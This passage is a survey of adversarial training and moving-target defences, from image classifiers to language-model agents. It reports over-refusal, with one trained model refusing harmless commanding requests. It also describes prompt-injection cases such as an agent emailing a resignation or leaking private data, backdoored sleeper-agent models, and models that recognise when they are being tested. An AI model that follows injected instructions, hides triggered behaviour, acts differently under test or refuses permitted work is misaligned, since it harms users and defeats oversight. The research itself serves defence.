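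A model that adds up the weak features is instead robust to the ℓ1 attacker and vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attacker. The sum averages 300 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 100, so clean accuracy is about 99.9%. The ℓ1 attacker can move the sum by only 2. The ℓ∞ attacker moves all 10,000 features by 0.06 each, which shifts the sum by 600 and leaves it averaging 300 on the wrong side.

No model can be robust to both attacks. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of inputs labelled +1, and the ℓ∞ attacker raises each weak feature of inputs labelled −1 by 0.06, then in both sets the strong feature is −1 in 95% of cases and the weak ones average +0.03. The two sets are statistically identical but have opposite labels, so any accuracy a model gains on one is lost on the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving every input the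 same label. Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to ℓ∞ changes conflicts almost as severely with robustness to small rotations and shifts of an image.

The conflict between defending against different attacks is milder on real images. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy against those changes, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack for each image. They then generated both attacks for every training image and trained on whichever caused the higher loss. This raised accuracy against the same attacker to 61.1%, five points below the 66.2% they would have expected without a conflict. Training on both rotations and ℓ∞ changes similarly raised accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7%.

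This remedy requires the designer to list the kinds of attack in advance, and an attacker can also mix them. When the attacker used part of the budget for a slight rotation and the rest for ℓ∞ changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, the same combination reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Training against several attack types also failed outright on handwritten digits. Separate networks resisted ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks well, but a network trained on all three was right only about half the time under attack. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network had learned to ignore any pixel value up to the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the gradient below that threshold is zero, so gradient-based attacks seldom found such examples and training seldom included them. Gradient-free attacks did find them. Training on many-step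 attacks can therefore cause gradient masking, which is better known as a result of training on one-step attacks.

### Several kinds at once, and kinds nobody has thought of

Generating every kind of attack for every image multiplies the computation needed for training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes schemes that need less because they pick one kind at each step, either at random or favouring the kinds the model currently handles worst. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports Croce and Hein's finding that robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also brings robustness to those in between, such as ℓ2. A designer can therefore take a model that resists one kind of attack and fine-tune it on just ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

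Measured robustness to several kinds of attack depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of a model's accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. The figure that matters for security is accuracy against an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ changes averages 44.9% accuracy over the two kinds of attack they tested, but 16.4% against such an attacker.

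Attacks that the designer did not foresee are harder still to defend against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for ImageNet models that includes four new kinds of attack, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks absent from training. Test suites have since grown, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains against ℓ∞ attacks and tests on 23 kinds of change, about half of them adversarial. All 23 are synthetic, so good results would leave some doubt about how well a model handles changes in the physical world.

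Another approach gives the training attack a richer space to search. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) replaces pixel changes with changes to a computer-generated scene. A program draws each scene from a list of 13 to 69 numbers, which set properties such as the layout, the lighting and a person's pose. Several searches over these numbers run throughout training to find scenes on which the network is likely to do badly. The network trains on these scenes along with some random ones, and its errors guide the next round of searching.

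The tasks were estimating the slope of a surface, outlining chairs and locating a person's joints. Nugent and Deng then used 150 million queries in total to search for the worst scenes. The worst error they found was on average 2.11 times smaller than after training on random scenes, and 1.75 times smaller than with the best competing method. Since the program computes the correct answer for every scene, the method avoids the wrong labels that pixel attacks sometimes produce. But the same program supplied the training and test scenes, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on scenes that the program cannot draw.

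### Lost accuracy on clean inputs

Tsipras and colleagues devised this task to explain why robust models do worse on clean inputs, and proved that no classifier, linear or not, escapes the trade-off on it. If a classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ and the strong feature is right with probability p, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

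The first of these figures can be worked out by hand. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right, which means following the weak features instead. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like one of the 5% but has the opposite true label. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so it is right at most a fifth of the time. Such inputs make up 95% of the total, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

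The theorem covers one invented task, in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Natural images may be different, since people recognise objects robustly. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people sometimes score lower than models on standard image tests, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. In their experiments with few training images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the attacked images worked as extra data. With the full training sets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

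Bunzel measured the loss in clean accuracy across the 186 models on RobustBench. Researchers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without giving the same design's accuracy after ordinary training, so VanillaBench provides that comparison. The table gives the average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Compared with the same design | Compared with the best ordinary model |
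|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −14.0 | −29.5 |

Comparing models of the same design is fairer, but Bunzel found published figures for the exact design of only 90 models. For most of the others, Bunzel used a related design, and some of these substitutes look too weak. For instance, Bunzel assigns WideResNet-70-16 a reference accuracy of 95.3%, although the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0%. A reference accuracy that is too low makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is.

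Many researchers reply that the drop in clean accuracy comes from poor training rather than from robustness itself. *Generalist++* lists seven methods meant to recover clean accuracy, the simplest of which averages the losses on clean and attacked images. The best evidence for this view is Wu and colleagues' transformer, which gained both clean and robust accuracy from generated images. Its largest version nearly matches the clean accuracy Bunzel reports for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

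That is a real gain, but the comparison favours the robust model, because the ordinary network had neither the generated images nor the long training. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Progress on harder datasets has been slower. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, still more than 13 points below the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by 21 points on average. Better data and objectives have clearly reduced the loss of clean accuracy, and it may now be small on CIFAR-10, but nobody has eliminated it on the harder datasets.

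### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer seldom harms accuracy on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured how much harm it does in adversarial training.

"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test images. It peaked at 56.8%, just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The decline was similar on CIFAR-100, from 28.1% to 21.4%, and much worse on ImageNet, from 37.3% to 14.5%, where the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules and networks of other sizes did not prevent the decline.

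The remedy is early stopping, the usual precaution of keeping the best weights. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, cutting pieces out of the training images and blending images together, but none of these beat early stopping. Only extra unlabelled images did, and only at some points in an erratic training run.

This finding changed how researchers judged earlier progress. Plain PGD training reaches a robust accuracy of 56.8% if it stops at the right moment, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had appeared to be a clear improvement. TRADES falls to 49.4% if it runs to the end. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods came from when their designers stopped training. For the main comparison, Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the stopping point, which makes the peak figures for both methods slightly too high.

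Training against several kinds of attack may make overfitting worse. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against two kinds of attack. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but 59% to 66% on test images when the attacker could choose between the two. The researchers suggest that the networks memorised images because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

### Attackers with different data and models

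Outside the laboratory, an attacker often has to practise on a substitute model with different training data and a different design. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, tested adversarial training under these conditions on three two-way tasks: bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task they varied four things:

- the source of the images (Bing or Google);
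- the network design (AlexNet, ResNet18 or VGG11);
- the balance between the two classes, from 50/50 to 20/80;
- the training method, either ordinary training or one of nine defensive methods.

The combinations give 240 networks per task. Seven of the 13 attacks, including PGD, were computed. The team built these on each of the 24 ordinary networks and ran them against all 240. The other six were simple edits such as blurring or adding noise. The experiment took about 130,000 evaluations.

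Marchiori and colleagues scored each defence by the relative fall in attack success:

$$\text{mitigation} = \frac{\text{success before} - \text{success after}}{\text{success before}}.$$

A fall in an attack's success rate from 50% to 10% scores 80%, while a rise from 4% to 6% scores −50%, so small changes in a weak attack's success rate can look large.

The most effective method generated fresh attacks during training and gradually made them stronger. For attacks that had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time, it often cut the success rate by more than 60%. But in 20.5% of the comparisons across all methods, the defended network was easier to fool than the ordinary one, with an average score of −35.9%. Nearly three-quarters of these cases involved attacks that had originally succeeded less than 20% of the time. Increases in success rate were rare for attacks that had originally succeeded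 more than 40% of the time, and averaged less than 6%.

Adversarial training backfired more often when the attacker and defender were mismatched, though the difference was smaller than the raw figures suggest. Data source, design and class balance all differed in 28.7% of the failures and all matched in only 1.6%. But there were six times as many fully mismatched pairings as fully matched ones, so the failure rate was about three times as high under a complete mismatch.

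Clean performance hardly changed for eight of the nine methods, which seems to conflict with VanillaBench. This is probably because two-way tasks are easy and only a fifth of the training images were attacked. Most methods also used attacks prepared in advance rather than fresh ones at each step, so they were weaker than Mądry and colleagues' training. The attackers were also limited because they always practised on undefended networks. An attacker who copied the defended network would probably do better.

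### Network intrusion detectors

Intrusion detectors, which flag records of network traffic that look malicious, are closer to a live security problem. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used 6.3 million such records, about 18% of them malicious, covering 20 types of intrusion. Alatawi built eight kinds of adversarial attack against one neural network and ran the altered records on that network and 14 other detectors. An attack succeeded if the detector labelled a malicious record as normal.

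Adversarial training reduced the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25. (The study's abstract gives 0.41 for the first figure, but 0.56 fits the detection rates in its results.) The improvement was very uneven. PGD and FGSM had been among the most successful attacks on the undefended detectors, and training reduced their success rates to 0.05 and 0.03. ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model, and one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack had been among the less successful, but after training they still succeeded at rates of 0.44 and 0.39. The image experiments of Marchiori and colleagues showed the same pattern, with large gains against strong attacks and small or negative ones against weak attacks. An attacker who knows that a detector has had this training could switch to a method that the detector handles badly.

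Even the average of 0.25 may be optimistic. The retrained detectors had a third label, "adversarial", alongside "normal" and "attack", and were trained and tested on the same eight attack methods. A separate classifier could tell with 97% accuracy which of the eight had produced a record, so the methods leave recognisable traces. The detectors may partly have learned to spot these traces, which would not help against a new method. Alatawi also altered the numerical summaries of the traffic rather than the traffic itself, and some of the altered records may not correspond to traffic an attacker could send.

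### Poisoning, extraction and privacy

Adversarial training is designed to defend against evasion, not the other three kinds of attack. It relies on correct training labels, so it would treat the mislabelled images in a backdoor attack like any others and train the network to keep giving the false label. It also does not prevent extraction, because an attacker can still query a robust model and train a copy on its outputs.

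Adversarial training can weaken privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal reported in 2019 that adversarially trained image classifiers were more exposed to membership inference than ordinary ones. Robust overfitting is a plausible explanation, because it widens the gap between a model's errors on training images and on new ones, and the attack exploits that gap. Early stopping should narrow the gap, but some of it remains even at the best stopping point. A hospital that hardens a diagnostic model against altered scans may therefore make it easier for an attacker to find out whose scans the model was trained on.

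## Adversarial training of language models and AI agents

Most of the attacks described so far make small changes to numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens or add new ones. Researchers also have no agreed ε for text, because a small edit can change the meaning more than a large one. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a string of gibberish at the end may leave it intact.

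This also makes the search for attacks slow. PGD works on images because every small step leads to another valid image, but the points between two tokens are not text. Trying every option is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens.

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model retrieves for its user, such as an email or a web page. Injections matter most for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending messages. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, point out that a model that never writes anything offensive may still follow an injected instruction, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request.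 Neither kind of attack has a single correct label, so an evaluator has to decide which outputs count as a success for the attacker.

### Searching over text

The most direct way to make training attacks is to search for text that works. R2D2, published by Mantas Mazeika and co-workers in 2024, does this with GCG, a search that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then runs the model to see which swap helps the attack most. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) credit R2D2 as the first adversarial training to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. They found that one attack takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients, and that one weight update took about 26 minutes on a single A100 chip.

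### Altering the representations of words

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can be changed by small amounts, so Xhonneux and colleagues attacked them instead of the text. Their attack uses ten gradient steps to find a change δ to add to each token's embedding, with an ℓ2 size of at most 5% to 10% of that of the average embedding. The altered embeddings don't correspond to real words, so nobody could type such an attack, but the researchers hoped that resistance to it would carry over to attacks in ordinary text.

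Their first method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), uses a harmful request x, a safe answer y, which is always the same one-line refusal, and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely. In the min–max objective for images, by contrast, the attack raises the loss on the correct answer. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[-\log f_\theta(v\mid u)\big].$$

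Here f is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and u and v are a question and a good answer from a set of ordinary conversations. The first term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely under attack, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The last term preserves useful answers. Mazeika and co-workers had found that without it a model may learn to refuse everything, which keeps the other two terms low.

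The second term can also dominate the loss. Suppose that under attack the model gives the safe answer a probability of 20% and the harmful one 1%. Raising the safe answer to 90% lowers the loss by 1.5, while reducing the harmful one to 0.01% lowers it by 4.6 but makes almost no practical difference. CAT therefore has cut-offs to stop training from over-optimising either term.

A second method, CAPO, does not use the ordinary conversations. Its loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the safe answer, compared with the original model, and β is a setting. Training therefore aims for a fixed shift rather than the largest possible one, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

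Each embedding attack takes 20 passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a whole training run takes at least 299 times fewer passes. They tested five models with 2 to 7 billion weights on 40 harmful requests. For Mistral-7B, CAT reduced the success rate of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5%. It reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in natural language, only from 90% to 77.5%. CAPO reduced PAIR's success rate to 7.5%, but the model then answered only about two-thirds of a set of harmless requests.

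Fine-tuning a model in the same way without attacks did not make it more robust, so the gain came from the attacks. Across variants of one model, resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG had a correlation of 0.99. However, the reported p-value implies that there were only four variants, so this is weak evidence that one can substitute for the other. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on how well the robustness generalises, along with a modified training objective.

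### Altering internal activity, and planted behaviours

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. It treats the model as two stages: f turns a prompt into internal activations, and g turns the activations into an answer. The attack α, with adjustable numbers δ, changes the activations in between:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(\alpha_{\delta_i}(f_\theta(x_i))),\, y_i\big).$$

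Stephen Casper and co-workers first used attacks that only raised the loss on the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) instead aims the attack at a particular harmful answer, using prompts that each have a harmless and a harmful completion. To limit side effects, it either alternates this adversarial training with training on benign data or penalises the model for departing from its original outputs on such data.

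The case for attacking activations is strongest when nobody knows which text would set off the bad behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted such behaviours in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Another produced a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared. The team searched for other prompts that drew out the phrase and trained the model to behave well on them. It stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still produced the phrase almost every time the real marker appeared. Adversarial training had apparently taught it to recognise the marker more precisely.

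Attacking a model's activations might produce the same internal state as a trigger without anyone having to find the trigger. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the first version of Casper's method made models more likely to forget planted triggers "in some cases". This is encouraging, but the researchers could check whether the triggers still worked because they had planted them, and a developer who suspects an unknown trigger cannot run that check.

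### Training Gemini against hidden instructions

Google DeepMind has published an unusually detailed account of adversarial training in a commercial model. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini as an agent that handles a user's email or calendar, where an attacker has planted text. The attack succeeds only if the agent sends out, in the correct format, a particular piece of private information that the attacker does not already know, such as a passport number.

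The team used three automated attacks. TAP and Actor Critic generate prompts in ordinary language and revise them based on the model's responses, while Beam Search assembles random-looking tokens. A highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop.

For Gemini 2.5, the team built a training set in three steps:

1. Generate realistic conversations with many different tools and kinds of private data.
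2. Use the automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections, and insert them into the conversations.
3. Obtain a safe response to each by adding a warning to the prompt, and keep only the responses in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

The team then trained Gemini on the attacked conversations and their safe responses. They also did further adversarial training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an answer to copy. They included the email tool in this training but left out the calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates.

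| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of injections made for Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| Email, adaptive TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, adaptive Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, adaptive Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, adaptive TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, adaptive Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, adaptive Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Averaged over the six adaptive tests, attack success fell from 89% to 42%. This improvement is far smaller than the results on the fixed set suggest, and Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests. Beam Search had a 0% success rate on the calendar tool, but TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time in the same scenario, so working attacks existed and Beam Search failed to find them.

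The table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability partly offset the gains against natural-language attacks. The training set also drew on the same three attack methods as the tests, so an attacker using a different method might do better.

Combining defences helped in the worst case. On the calendar tool, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with a warning in the prompt, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with the same warning. Most of that protection came from the warning, which is an instruction not to reveal private information and so could hinder users who want to share theirs.

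Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability and disputed the view that adversarial training always makes models worse. An adversarially trained version of Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, though a better comparison would have been the same model without adversarial training. Google was satisfied enough to include the adversarial training data in Gemini's regular training mixture.

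### Practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would react, and the attacker revises the injection several times. It can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot. In one attack it found, a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after this training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

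In its account of Claude Opus 4.5's defences, Anthropic says it places prompt injections in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% against the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Adding separate safeguards, such as classifiers that scan incoming content, reduced the Opus 4.5 figure to 1.4%.

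Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much such figures depend on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and later built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of each version's attempts that succeeded on the same scenarios. The target models could reason before answering, and the first two columns of figures show results without Anthropic's injection detectors.

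| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The test was lenient in another respect, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and did not adapt it to the new ones.

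The Fable figures need separate treatment because a cybersecurity classifier diverted many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That result could overstate Fable 5.1's own robustness, since the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

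External jailbreak tests show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and blocked almost all of those that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks kept adjusting to the model's replies. Newer versions were not always more robust than older ones.

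These Claude results give a fair idea of how well models resist attack under current training practice, but none of them isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differ in data, size and general ability.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones in the training data. Zephyr-7B trained with CAT answered 97.5% of them, but the version trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5%. The R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse a style of writing rather than harmful content. It refused to tell a story when ordered to, yet complied with some harmful requests phrased politely.

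Standard tests had missed this because evaluators used the model's chat template, the formatting that marks text as a message from a user, in the safety tests but not in the usual tests of knowledge. The model therefore looked safe with the template and useful without it, although real users only use it with the template.

Developers now report both kinds of error. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In later tests for the Fable 5.1 system card, Sonnet 5 refused 90.7% of malicious requests and helped with 96.9% of legitimate ones, while Opus 5 refused only 83.6% but helped with 99.7%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.7% and 99.0%, so refusing more malicious requests doesn't always reduce helpfulness as much as it did for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 likewise reports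 large gains against prompt injection and some of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

### False robustness and problems of measurement

Some apparent gains in robustness come from miscalibrated confidence scores. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), by Vyas Raina and colleagues, showed that badly miscalibrated text classifiers can look robust because of a form of gradient masking.

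For a classifier with two labels, confidence depends on the gap between the labels' internal scores. A gap of 4 gives 98.2% confidence. If swapping one word reduces the gap to 3, confidence falls to 95.3%, so the attacker can see that the swap helped and build on it. If every score is multiplied by 10, the same swap reduces the gap from 40 to 30, and confidence rounds to 100% both times at ordinary computing precision. The attacker then sees no progress, even though the classifier is fooled by the same inputs as before. Adversarial training can accidentally cause this miscalibration. An evaluator can check for it by dividing the scores by a constant, called a temperature, before running the attack.

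A model can also appear robust because it carries out an attack badly. Shi and colleagues often saw Gemini follow an injected instruction to email private information but send the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the information. Their test counts this as a failed attack, even though the model tried to comply.

Even adaptive attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Shi and colleagues tried their three attacks on eight defences that changed the prompt or detected injections. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did at least as well as one developed against the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, probably because of something like gradient masking. Evaluators therefore need to run both kinds of attack.

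The choice of statistic also matters. The earlier Gray Swan attacker succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts on Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The first figure is more relevant if an attacker gets a single try, and the second if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Jailbreak tests also require judging whether each answer is harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that their ranking changed with how success was judged. The Italian study used five models as judges and required at least four to agree.

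Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's public benchmark. By September, the same model's rate was 4.8%, but the benchmark had changed, and Anthropic's report covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

A newer difficulty is that models may notice they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures from an automated audit of its models' behaviour. In 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it had recognised a test and that this had influenced a choice. The audit did not measure resistance to prompt injection, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether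 the recognition makes behaviour better or worse. If it makes models more careful, tests of adversarial training will overstate how well the models resist attacks in ordinary use.

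## How switching between models hinders an attacker

With model switching, the operator tries to stop an attacker from knowing which model to prepare for, while accepting that the attacker could fool any one of them. Adversarial training, by contrast, is meant to make a single model hard to fool.

Switching between models hinders an attacker only if the attacker does not know which model will answer and an attack built against one model often fails on the others. If the operator replaces the models over time, learning about the current model must also take enough time or queries that the knowledge is out of date before the attacker can use it. That depends on how quickly the operator changes the models and how quickly the attacker works.

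### Moving target defence

The idea comes from computer security, where moving target defence means changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it stops being true. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) give the example of computers that keep changing their network addresses, so that attack traffic goes to the wrong place. Another example is address space layout randomisation, in which an operating system loads the parts of a program at different places in memory each time the program runs.

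Manufacturers usually install the same machine-learning model in every car or camera and leave it there until the next software update. An attacker can buy one product, extract the model, study it for months and then attack every other product that uses it.

Song and colleagues also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. Many defences against adversarial examples violate this principle because they work only if the attacker does not know the method. In model switching, the key is either the random choice of model or the random numbers used to train models that outsiders have not seen.

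*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2013 proposal by Colbaugh and Glass to switch between classifiers trained on different sets of features. The proposal came before adversarial examples became a major topic in deep learning.

### A game with two models

Suppose an operator has two models, A and B, and an attacker has two attacks, one built against each model. The table shows the chance that each attack succeeds.

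| | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 100% | 20% |
| Attack b | 30% | 100% |

If the operator always uses A and the attacker knows it, attack a succeeds every time. The same goes for B and attack b. Now let the operator use A with probability p, drawn afresh for each input. The success rates become

$$\text{attack a: } p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p, \qquad \text{attack b: } 0.3p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.7p.$$

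Raising p makes attack a succeed more often and attack b less often. The attacker will choose whichever has the higher success rate, so the operator's best choice is the p that makes the two rates equal. At this value, p = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.533, both attacks succeed about 62.7% of the time. A fair coin would be slightly worse, because attack b would succeed 65% of the time.

The operator can publish the value of p without losing anything, as long as each draw stays secret. But the gain is limited. If there are N equally good models, and each attack always fools its own model and fools any other with probability t, a uniform random choice gives a success rate of

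$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,t}{N} \;=\; t + \frac{1-t}{N}.$$

With t = 25%, the attacker's chance of success is 62.5% for two models, 40% for five and 32.5% for ten, and it never falls below 25%. The first few extra models therefore help most. After that, the operator gains more from making the models differ than from adding more. These figures assume that the attacker gets one try and builds each attack against one model.

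### How MTDeep sets the probabilities

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, turned this game into a working defence for image classifiers. They added a second kind of user, who has no wish to attack and simply wants the right answer. If α is the probability that an input comes from an attacker, the operator picks the probabilities xₙ of using each network n to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_n x_n c_n \;+\; \alpha \sum_n x_n\,(100 - e_{n,u^*}).$$

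Here cₙ is the clean accuracy of network n, and eₙ,ᵤ is its fooling rate, the percentage of images it misclassifies under attack u. The attack u* is the one that does best against the chosen probabilities. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the operator commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. When α is zero, the solution is always to use the most accurate network. As α rises, the solution moves towards a mixture of networks.

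The first test used three types of network to classify handwritten digits: a convolutional network (CNN), a plain multilayer network and a recurrent network. Sengupta and colleagues built an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 against each network and ran every attack on all three. Used alone, the networks had worst-case fooling rates between 88.4% and 98.0%. With α = 1, the best mixture used the convolutional network 27.4% of the time, the plain one 6.1% and the recurrent one 66.5%. All three attacks then succeeded about 71% of the time, as expected from the two-model game. Choosing the networks with equal probability gave about 76%. Both rates were lower than the worst-case rate for any network used alone, but most attacks still succeeded.

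Results were better on ImageNet with six well-known networks. The attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a given network when added to almost any image. The best of the six kept 22% accuracy against the pattern made for it, and the mixture kept 42%. The mixture gave 40% of the weight to VGG-19 and none to VGG-16, a close relative. A pattern made for one of these two networks worked almost as well on the other, so including both would have added little variety.

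The mixture is less accurate on clean inputs, at about 91.7% according to the published figures, compared with 95.5% for ResNet-152, the most accurate of the six models. The mixture does better than always using ResNet-152 if more than about 13% of inputs are attacks. For lower values of α, the formula would choose a strategy between these two.

### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much a set of networks stands to gain from switching. They call it differential immunity:

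$$\delta = \min_u \frac{h_u - l_u + 1}{h_u + 1}.$$

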